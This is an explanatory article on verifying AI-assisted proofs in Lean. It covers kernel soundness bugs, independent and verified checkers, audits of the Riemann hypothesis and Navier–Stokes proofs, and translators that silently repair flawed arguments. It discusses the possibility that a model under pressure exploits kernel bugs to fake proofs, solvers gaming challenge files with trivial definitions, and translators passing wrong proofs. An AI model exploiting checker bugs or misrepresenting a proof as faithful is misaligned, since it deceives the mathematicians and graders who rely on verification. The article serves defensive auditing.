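The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator whenever a proof might be "malicious". It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category, regardless of intent. Torres notes that Buzzard also names comparator as the tool for this purpose.

Some faster tools do a similar comparison without the same isolation. One, documented in Axiom Math's *verify proof*, gives separate error messages for a changed theorem, a changed definition, a disallowed axiom and an unfinished proof, so an author can see what to fix. But the tool trusts the Lean environment where the code runs, and Axiom Math advises anyone with untrusted code to add a check that runs the proof in isolation.

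Comparator depends on the challenge file being right, so it can't replace reading the statement. It can also accept a useless solution if the challenge asks the solver to supply a definition. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks for a statement P together with a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The expected P is "true" or "false", but a solver could define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires an additional check of every solution that supplies a definition, possibly by a person.

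### Could a kernel bug be involved?

Every test so far relies on the kernel to reject invalid proofs. A soundness bug is an error that can make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone can use such a bug to "prove" anything.

AI systems made these bugs much easier to find in 2026. On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026), the bug did not affect people who used comparator.

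On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture, which mathematicians believe is true, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction.

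De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel did not check part of one kind of definition. The bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and the developers posted a fix an hour after it was reported.

More worryingly, Kumar's code also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which had been public for about a week, and Kumar's code happened to get past both checkers in the versions used. Anyone who relies on a second checker therefore has to keep it up to date as well.

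Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is critical of independent proof checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them takes a lot of memory, and he compares it to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He doesn't claim that other systems are immune to soundness bugs, since people have found them in Isabelle too.

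Better evidence for independent checkers came two days after Paulson's post, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), at least one could have let a false proof through comparator unless the user had added an external checker.

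A second checker helps more the more independently its author wrote it. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its author had carried over the relevant part of the official kernel. The same problem arises with two language models that have learned the same false rule.

### Verified checkers

In October, Lean's developers added independent checking to the standard software. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. `lake check --paranoid` adds four other checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean, and a version of the official kernel with extra protection against memory errors.

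The two newest checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so its algorithm can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof" and answers doubts about whether Lean's logic is sound.

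Con-leche is a Lean program, so one remaining assumption is that Lean's compiler works correctly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both programs in the same way.

There is also an apparent circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But a kernel bug would make that proof wrong only if the proof depended on the bug, and an accidental dependence seems unlikely.

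Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the worry that an AI system would use a kernel bug to fake a proof theoretical. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Even so, models are now good at finding such bugs, and pressure to deliver a proof could lead a model to look for one. Running extra checkers as a precaution takes little time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

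### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A month later, people used these tools on a much larger proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and had no full written version, so nobody could check it by reading. By the next day, people had answered all four of Buzzard's questions, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct.

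The statement was the easy part of the audit because Mathlib already contained a definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. As defined there, it is the claim that every zero s of the function has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on.

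Two details show the care that a formal statement needs. The definition writes the exceptions as −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the first exception is correctly −2, and the formula avoids the problem that zero caused in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must have one in Lean.

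Alpöge proved four further theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein published all five statements with an explanation of why they mean what their names suggest. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to that explanation.

Compiling the code required a powerful computer but no special skill. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the release. Dozens of other people reported successful builds, which produced identical exported proofs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also records that every Mathlib file in the build was byte-for-byte identical to the official copy, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function.

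The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. To check that they state what was intended, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Two separately written tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, then compared the file's statements with those in Alpöge's code. Both comparisons showed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

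Several kernels checked the proof itself. The table shows some of the results that Sutherland recorded on the first day.

| Checker | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Under two hours |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the exported proof | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
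| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not stated |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined to check | Not stated |

In the last row, the older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. This doesn't indicate an error in the proof, and the latest version of con-leche supports that kind of definition. Similarly, lean4lean ran out of its default number of steps on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An auditor who sees a checker stop should find out whether it rejected the proof or failed to finish.

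Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, so the model that had helped write the proof also helped check it. This would be a serious weakness in prose review, which relies on the model's judgment, but here separate programs determine whether the proof passes, and anyone can rerun them. Sutherland published the exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes, with instructions for checking it. The check takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and under four minutes on 64 threads with con-leche.

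On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in paranoid mode. After five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof, and the five statements matched the challenge file. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check in a sandbox and got the same result.

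## What a Lean proof says about the written argument

An audited Lean proof whose formal statement matches the theorem shows that the theorem is true. The written proof may still be wrong, because Lean checks only the formal proof, which can use different reasoning. News reports often don't distinguish the two claims. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is a reasonable claim about the theorem, but the written paper has to be checked separately.

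### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis and colleagues show the difference with school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. The written proof takes −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, concludes that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and adds that both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) = 1. The proof squares the wrong factor, and the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Its last claim is also false, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. But the theorem is true, because (x − 1)² is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1.

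Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked for the same argument in Lean, as code that compiles. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A proof of this kind can be very short:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
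  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have put the written factorisation in the `have` line. The `ring` tactic would then have failed, and the author would have found the mistake.

A translator can also replace a correct argument. In another example, A is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers in which the entry aᵢⱼ equals aⱼᵢ. The theorem is that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is nonnegative. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has zeros off its diagonal, which turns the sum into a sum of squares. The model's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates. It expands the sum into the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, each of which is a square because A is symmetric. Both proofs are correct, but Lean never checked the change of coordinates, so it would not have caught a mistake there.

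A Lean proof is some evidence that the written proof is correct, because it rules out one way for the written proof to be wrong, which is that the theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that formalisation of this kind "may offer no confidence in the original NL argument", where NL means natural language. The evidence is weaker when a system is better at guessing true theorems. Suppose that 50 of 100 papers have correct written proofs and that every true theorem gets a Lean proof. If 25 of the 50 flawed papers still state true theorems, then 75 papers have Lean proofs, and 50 of them (67%) have correct written proofs. If 45 of the flawed papers state true theorems, the share is only 53% (50 of 95).

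### Why translators repair mistakes

A typical system starts with a correct Lean statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the draft proves the statement, but no step checks that it still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, a draft that follows it faithfully can never pass, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

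In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how AI systems handle wrong steps when translating them into Lean. They took steps that people had marked as correct, altered them to make them false, and had eight systems translate both versions. An automatic prover then tried to prove or disprove each translated statement. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

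One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and an altered version of it changed a later number from 45 to 51. The translator Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible assumption.

All four translators trained specifically for this task often corrected errors silently. Those that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made silent corrections much less often. The test can miss many changes of meaning, because it detects a change only if it makes a true step false or a false step true. It would not detect the change in the matrix example, where both arguments are correct.

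Translation into Lean can also silently correct people's mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, so that the sizes of the matrices no longer matched. The Lean statement could not compile with the error, and the system corrected the error while trying to make the code compile.

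### Which Navier–Stokes theorem Lean proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous question is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a written proof that it can, along with a Lean formalisation. An internal system found the argument about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

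According to the description of OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code proves two theorems for every positive viscosity:

- In ordinary three-dimensional space, there are smooth initial data and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution exists for all time with uniformly bounded kinetic energy.
- In a periodic space, where the flow repeats in every direction, there are smooth periodic initial data and a smooth periodic force for which no smooth solution exists for all time.

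These are alternatives (C) and (D) in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem. Both allow an external force, so neither settles whether solutions to the fluid equations can break down without one.

In the main theorem of OpenAI's paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest and the flow stays within a bounded region. Its energy stays bounded, but its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The repository's summary of the two formal theorems doesn't include these details, so anyone who wants to rely on one of the details would need to look for it in the Lean code.

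According to the repository's description, the code formalises "the results presented" in the paper. This is a narrower claim than that the code follows the paper's argument, although those results include the paper's lemmas.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code and found two differences. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F on a torus (here, a square with opposite edges joined) and a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The lemma uses the derivatives of F to limit the size of φ and its derivatives. In the paper, limiting φ and its derivatives up to order m requires m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, as do similar theorems elsewhere in the code.

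Both proofs break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. To get φ from F, they divide the size of each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|, which can make the wave larger by a factor of about |k|. Each extra derivative of F guarantees that the waves shrink by another factor of |k|. The paper uses four extra derivatives, so the waves have size about 1/|k|³ after the division. The number of pairs k at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum over r of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative to offset the division, so it adds up waves of size about 1/|k|⁴.

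The paper's count is therefore right if its limit on the division holds. The Lean version assumes more than it needs, but this doesn't affect the final theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. Still, the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined don't prove the bound as the paper states it.

The other difference is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

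The reasoning differs too. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators, which requires an extra derivative. So Lean didn't check whether the paper applied the cited theorem correctly. This matters because misapplied theorems are a common source of error in AI-written proofs, and one caused Aletheia's proof 7A to fail.

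Bastounis and colleagues did much of the comparison by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They also asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each passage, and it reported the differences in a little over three minutes. But they named the passage in their prompts and said they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that a model would find such differences without a hint.

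They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Reed (2026), writing on the news site El-Balad.com, quotes Hansen as saying that they don't call it correct either, and that both proofs may well solve the problem. The headline includes the words "Proof Error", but the article describes a mismatch between two proofs, which need not mean that either contains an error. The article includes no response from OpenAI.

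### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. It starts from an invented textbook passage. The author lists all polynomials of a certain kind and picks one, p. The author then defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. Finally, the author sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

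The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if some value of n gives an unsolvable equation. If none does, the passage is about a number that doesn't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when there are at least nine x's, no program can correctly decide whether to refuse for every polynomial on the list.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. The translator's problem is harder. A device that could solve the halting problem could determine whether the equation has a solution for any particular n, because a program that tries every combination of x's stops exactly when it finds one. Someone could then use the device on n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, looking for a value with no solution. If every n has a solution, this search never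 ends. The device can't determine in every case whether the search will end, because the search uses the device at each step and so is not an ordinary program. More complicated definitions add further layers of searching, and each layer makes the problem harder.

Lean doesn't prevent a mistranslation here. For example, if p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no n fits the definition. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

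### What the theorem means for ordinary papers

The theorem rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every polynomial on an infinite list, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. Similarly, no program can decide every statement about whole numbers, but people and AI systems regularly prove such statements in Lean.

The theorem also depends on which answers the translator may give. Bastounis and colleagues require it always to produce either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible. The theorem would not apply to a translator that could also answer "unknown". Given the textbook passage, such a translator could request a proof that n exists, or it could state the identity in Lean with the existence of n as an explicit assumption. A careful referee would also ask for the proof, since the argument needs it and the author has left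 it out. In most papers, the author can prove that the defined objects exist and could supply the proof on request.

The theorem also doesn't explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes code. Comparing the formal proofs with the paper shows that the proofs took other routes, so the differences didn't come from an undecidable question about what a passage means. For everyday work, a better explanation is that the usual test counts any proof Lean accepts as a success. Developers can change that test, but they still need a way to measure whether two proofs match.

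### Checking whether two proofs match

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, set out four conditions for a faithful formalisation:

1. Lean accepts the code.
2. The proof is complete, with no placeholders such as `sorry`.
3. The formal theorem has the same meaning as the written one.
4. The formal proof follows the written proof's strategy, including its intermediate lemmas, and adds no assumptions.

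Lean can check conditions 1 and 2. Conditions 3 and 4 require comparing code with prose, so they need a judge, which in this system is a language model. Jana and colleagues point out that the comparison is undecidable in general, so no judge can get every case right, but one may still do well on ordinary cases.

The AIProver system trains a model to formalise research mathematics and also improves the software that runs the model. On 771 theorems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 produced Lean that compiled for 92.2% within four attempts, but gave a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. With AIProver, these figures rose to 100% and 79.8%. A theorem counted as right only if it passed two comparisons by each of two model judges.

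None of these figures covers condition 4. Jana and colleagues don't score it because they know of no reliable check, and they consider model judges far less reliable on proofs than on theorem statements. During training, AIProver gets a slightly higher reward if its proof is about as long as a reference proof in Lean. This discourages very long or very compressed code, but it can't detect a changed argument. For example, the correct and incorrect factorisations of the cubic have the same length.

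Model judges can fail even on theorem statements. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote complaints from members of the Lean community. In one book, Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry text, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved only results that were already in Mathlib. These complaints concern particular books and don't give an error rate for all 26.

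Another option is to translate the whole Lean proof back into prose, as Mei and Douglas do with theorem statements, and compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to check both the new translation and the comparison, which raises the same problem in the other direction. This objection holds if the goal is a guarantee, but the comparison could still help find differences, because a reader who sees (x − 1)²(x + 1) in one version and (x − 1)(x + 1)² in the other knows which part to check.

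A stricter option is to freeze the paper's intermediate claims in Lean before starting on the proofs, as Armstrong does with the most important lemmas. If the wrong factorisation had been frozen this way, no translator could have completed the cubic proof. If Lemma 8.6 had been frozen, the translator would have had to prove the four-derivative bound or report failure. The prose between the claims would remain unchecked, and a reader would still have to compare each frozen claim with the paper, but comparing two statements is much easier than comparing two long proofs.

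### When the difference matters

Someone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the written one. Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, had no full written version, and the Lean code alone established the theorem.

The difference matters when someone uses another part of the paper. Mathematicians often borrow a lemma or a method, and a long proof's lemmas can be more useful than its theorem. Suppose a later author applies Lemma 8.6 to a function with four derivatives but no fifth. The Lean theorem gives no bound in that case, so the author has to rely on the written proof or prove the stronger version separately. Readers would not learn this from a citation that describes the paper as "verified in Lean".

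Grading is meant to assess the written argument. A student who submits the wrong proof about the cubic should lose marks, but a grader that translates the proof and reports Lean's result would pass it. This is a false acceptance, even though Lean's check was correct. The same weakness affects any verifier agent that translates a proof step by step, including the systems that check model-written solutions in Lean.

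The error can also spread through training. If a developer labels written proofs as correct because their Lean versions compile, a model trained on them will learn from some broken arguments as if they were correct. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because rewarding a generator whenever the translator succeeds does little to discourage mistakes that the translator repairs. Bastounis and colleagues have a related concern that wrong written proofs would harm future AI systems, which learn from mathematical literature and need it to be correct.

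People also learn from written proofs. A reader who studies a flawed argument because Lean has confirmed its theorem may misunderstand why the theorem holds and then try the same reasoning on a problem where it fails.

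## Choosing the checks for a given result

One reading of a proof by a cheap model can cost less than a cent, while a complete formal proof can take billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models write. Few results justify every check, and a cheap check that finds an error makes the expensive ones unnecessary. How much checking to do depends mainly on how much harm accepting a wrong proof would do, what share of the claims a program can compute, how much of the subject Lean's library covers, and whether readers need the argument or only the theorem.

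### Setting the budget

Another check is worth running if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the proof is still wrong after the checks so far, d is the chance that the new check would catch the error, L is the loss from relying on a wrong proof, and c is the price of the check. Suppose p is 1/7, roughly the share of wrong proofs among those that all three of Grayzel's judges accepted, and the new check catches half of all errors. A 16-cent reading by a stronger model is then worth paying for if a false acceptance would cost more than a little over $2. A $1,000 day of an expert's time is worth it only if the loss would exceed $14,000.

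The inequality leaves out the correct proofs that a stricter check would reject, and nobody knows p or d precisely for a research proof. But it shows why a practice exercise and a theorem that others will build on need different checks.

Reviewers should test computable claims early, because one counterexample can make the remaining checks unnecessary. If a proof is mostly a finite computation, like the one about nine-seat elections, it may be enough to run programs that use exact arithmetic and carefully read the argument that reduces the theorem to that computation. Code can test much less of a proof about limits or about objects that nobody constructs, so more of the effort should go to reading or to Lean.

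How much work formalisation takes depends largely on how much of the required mathematics is already in Mathlib. A quick test is to try writing the theorem's statement using only Mathlib. If the statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture did, people have to review those too, and formally proving only a few risky lemmas may be a better use of their time. A theorem with a short statement can still take a lot of work to prove formally. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its formal proof needed modular curves, Hecke algebras and much else that Mathlib lacked.

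An audited Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem. If readers also need the argument, some of the checking effort has to go to the written proof.

### The options side by side

| Check | What an acceptance certifies | Main remaining error | Evidence on reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose review | This reader found no error, by this standard | A gap the reader missed, or a false belief shared with the writer | Comparisons with expert grades, mostly on contest and university problems; rates vary widely | About 0.2 to 16 cents for a model to grade an olympiad proof |
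| Prose review with code | The same, and the tested claims hold in the cases the program covered | A wrong step that no program tested, or a test of the wrong claim | A few comparisons with and without code, with mixed results | The reading, plus writing and running the tests |
| Partial formalisation | The chosen steps follow from the listed assumptions | An error in the remaining prose, or a false assumption | No general error rate; it depends on which steps stay in prose | 33,000 lines of Lean for the unit distance result, assuming two known theorems |
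| Full formalisation | The formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms | A formal statement that doesn't match the written one | Tests of statement match and a record of kernel bugs; no measured rate for audited proofs | From a few days on consumer subscriptions to billions of tokens |

One error rate per row would be misleading. A verifier's error rate on olympiad proofs doesn't carry over to research papers, and the number of kernel bugs doesn't measure the chance that a particular proof depends on one. The short spike in kernel bugs that Breitner recalls from 2026 partly reflects how hard people were looking for them.

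### What it cost to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. About two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. The repair took a year, and the 129-page proof appeared in 1995.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof. The internal model has no public price, but at an assumed $10 per million tokens, the tokens would cost about $60,000.

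The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others. It compiles each proof separately, assuming the statements it uses. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, nobody had checked the whole structure together. One agent therefore told colleagues to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The team then recompiled every theorem outside the platform and built everything as a single project. Comparator and nanoda accepted the result.

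A clean build of the 13 million lines takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that he had to borrow a machine of that size, with 500 gigabytes of memory. Maintaining the project also takes work. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the proof files, and 5,672 of them (19%) needed individual repair.

Anthropic published Claude's own assessment that the code is "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file.

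This effort was hardly worth its cost as a check on Fermat's Last Theorem, because after thirty years the theorem was already very unlikely to be wrong. It is more useful as evidence of what it might cost to check a new and doubtful proof of similar depth. Smaller results cost far less to check. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days.

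### Grading a thousand olympiad proofs

Suppose a research team wants to grade a thousand olympiad proofs to compare several models. Prose review is enough, because the team has reference solutions and one wrong mark does little harm. Translating the proofs into Lean might repair mistakes that should lose marks.

At the prices Grayzel paid in May 2026, grading the whole set would cost about $1.60 with GPT-OSS-120B, $8.65 with the panel of three cheap judges, and about $162 with Claude Opus 4.7. With the panel this cheap, human time is the main expense, and it is best spent on proofs on which the judges disagree.

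By Grayzel's published rates, all three judges passed 310 of the benchmark's 1,000 proofs and all three failed about 457, which leaves about 233 with a split verdict. The unanimous passes include 45 wrong proofs, but only about 12 of the unanimous failures are correct. If people marked the 233 split cases without error, wrong verdicts would fall from 121 under the unanimous rule to about 57. At 15 minutes a proof, this would take 58 hours, compared with 250 for marking all 1,000.

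The team should also have people mark a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because the judges' error rates may differ on the team's own set. If the team wants to rank proofs by quality, a frontier model may be worth the extra money. In Grayzel's sample of 200, the rank correlation with human marks was 0.70 to 0.72 for the frontier models and 0.62 to 0.68 for the individual cheap judges.

### Filtering proof attempts during a search

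During a search, a stricter check usually follows the filter. False rejections therefore matter more than false acceptances, which waste only the effort spent on that check.

Take again a system that submits 1,000 proofs, 50 of them correct. Suppose that each is meant to prove a different theorem, and that an attempt to formalise one costs $50. Formalising everything would cost $50,000. The three-judge panel costs less than $9, and its error rates on IMO-GradingBench would give these results:

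| Filter | Correct proofs kept (of 50) | Wrong proofs kept (of 950) | Cost of formalising the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | $50,000 |
| Majority vote | 46 | 154 | $10,000 |
| Unanimous vote | 39 | 65 | $5,200 |

The majority vote keeps about seven more correct proofs than the unanimous vote and costs $4,800 more, or roughly $700 for each additional proof. The extra cost is justified if proving each of those theorems is worth at least that much.

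The answer changes if all 1,000 candidates are attempts at the same theorem. One correct proof is then enough, and the unanimous rule will very probably keep at least one of the 50 correct ones. But if only one candidate is correct, the unanimous rule rejects it 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the majority vote.

Grayzel's judges had reference solutions, which a team working on new theorems won't have. The team should therefore test its own filter on proofs it has already checked before choosing a rule.

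The Fermat project also usually had separate agents check that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it formally. Their mistakes show why it helps to combine methods. One reviewer accepted a false lemma after arguing through a case in prose, and another agent found the counterexample by computing that case. A different reviewer cancelled a factor r from both sides of an equation where this wasn't allowed. (On a 12-hour clock, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, but 3 and 9 are different.) Another agent objected, and the reviewer withdrew its approval. If nobody had noticed, the project would have lost time but would not have accepted a false theorem, because Lean would have rejected every attempted proof of the lemma.

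### Announcing a solution to an open problem

Claimed solutions to famous problems need much more checking, because most are wrong and other people will build on the ones they accept. In the first year after a prize for Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs. Readers of an announcement usually want the argument as well as the theorem, so Lean alone won't satisfy them. OpenAI's October withdrawals show the risk of relying only on prose.

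A result from the same month is an example of a thorough announcement. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers in a list of n add up to 0. The standard method takes about n² steps, and under the 3SUM hypothesis no method could lower the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis put the lowest possible exponent at 3 for the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had used both hypotheses for years to argue that many other problems are hard.

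Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Claude model discovered the main algorithm while working on a cryptography problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. The Fermat formalisation was much larger, and the session used less than 0.3% as many tokens.

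Code could do little to check the central claim. A program can confirm that the algorithm gives right answers on short lists, but a timing test can't confirm the exponent, because n² and n^1.9992 are too close at any practical size. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger, and it isn't twice as large until n has 377 digits. The result therefore needed a proof that people or Lean could check.

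Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of the model's arguments with published results, and derived a version that answers queries one at a time. They also took full responsibility for the paper. When two experts have rebuilt an argument, that is good evidence that it makes sense, but as authors they can't replace independent referees.

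Once the paper was complete, Anthropic used a model to formalise the main results, along with every earlier result they rely on. The formal proof covers the two refutations for whole numbers. It doesn't cover the paper's algorithms for lists of arbitrary real numbers, or its faster method for networks whose links all have the same length, so readers depend on the written proofs for those.

Other researchers can also build on a readable paper. By November 17, Chan, Itakura and colleagues had found a different algorithm for 3SUM that avoids the matrix methods of the first. Their paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026), also removes the need for random choices from the algorithms for real numbers.

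Three days later, three more AI-assisted results appeared at once. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them by how "digested" they were, starting with the most readable:

1. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity. A proof that their solutions can break down in finite time, with no external force, came as a paper that people can read.
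2. A proof of the same behaviour for the Navier–Stokes equations came with a rougher paper. Its general strategy is clear, but it still needs proper writing.
3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis came only as Lean code.

All three have Lean proofs, so the list ranks them mainly by how much a reader can learn from each. The 3SUM paper would be near the top. The Riemann proof is at the bottom because its written versions, which Torres says ran to more than 250,000 pages, would take about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

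The bottom of the list is enough for some purposes. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading the proof. Anyone who wants to use the proof's methods has to wait for an explanation, which the Lean and Mathlib communities left to future work when they certified the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, begins some of that work by dividing the argument into 14 components. It also isolates one difficult estimate and includes a separate Lean check that the hypothesis follows from it, so readers can see where the hard part is.

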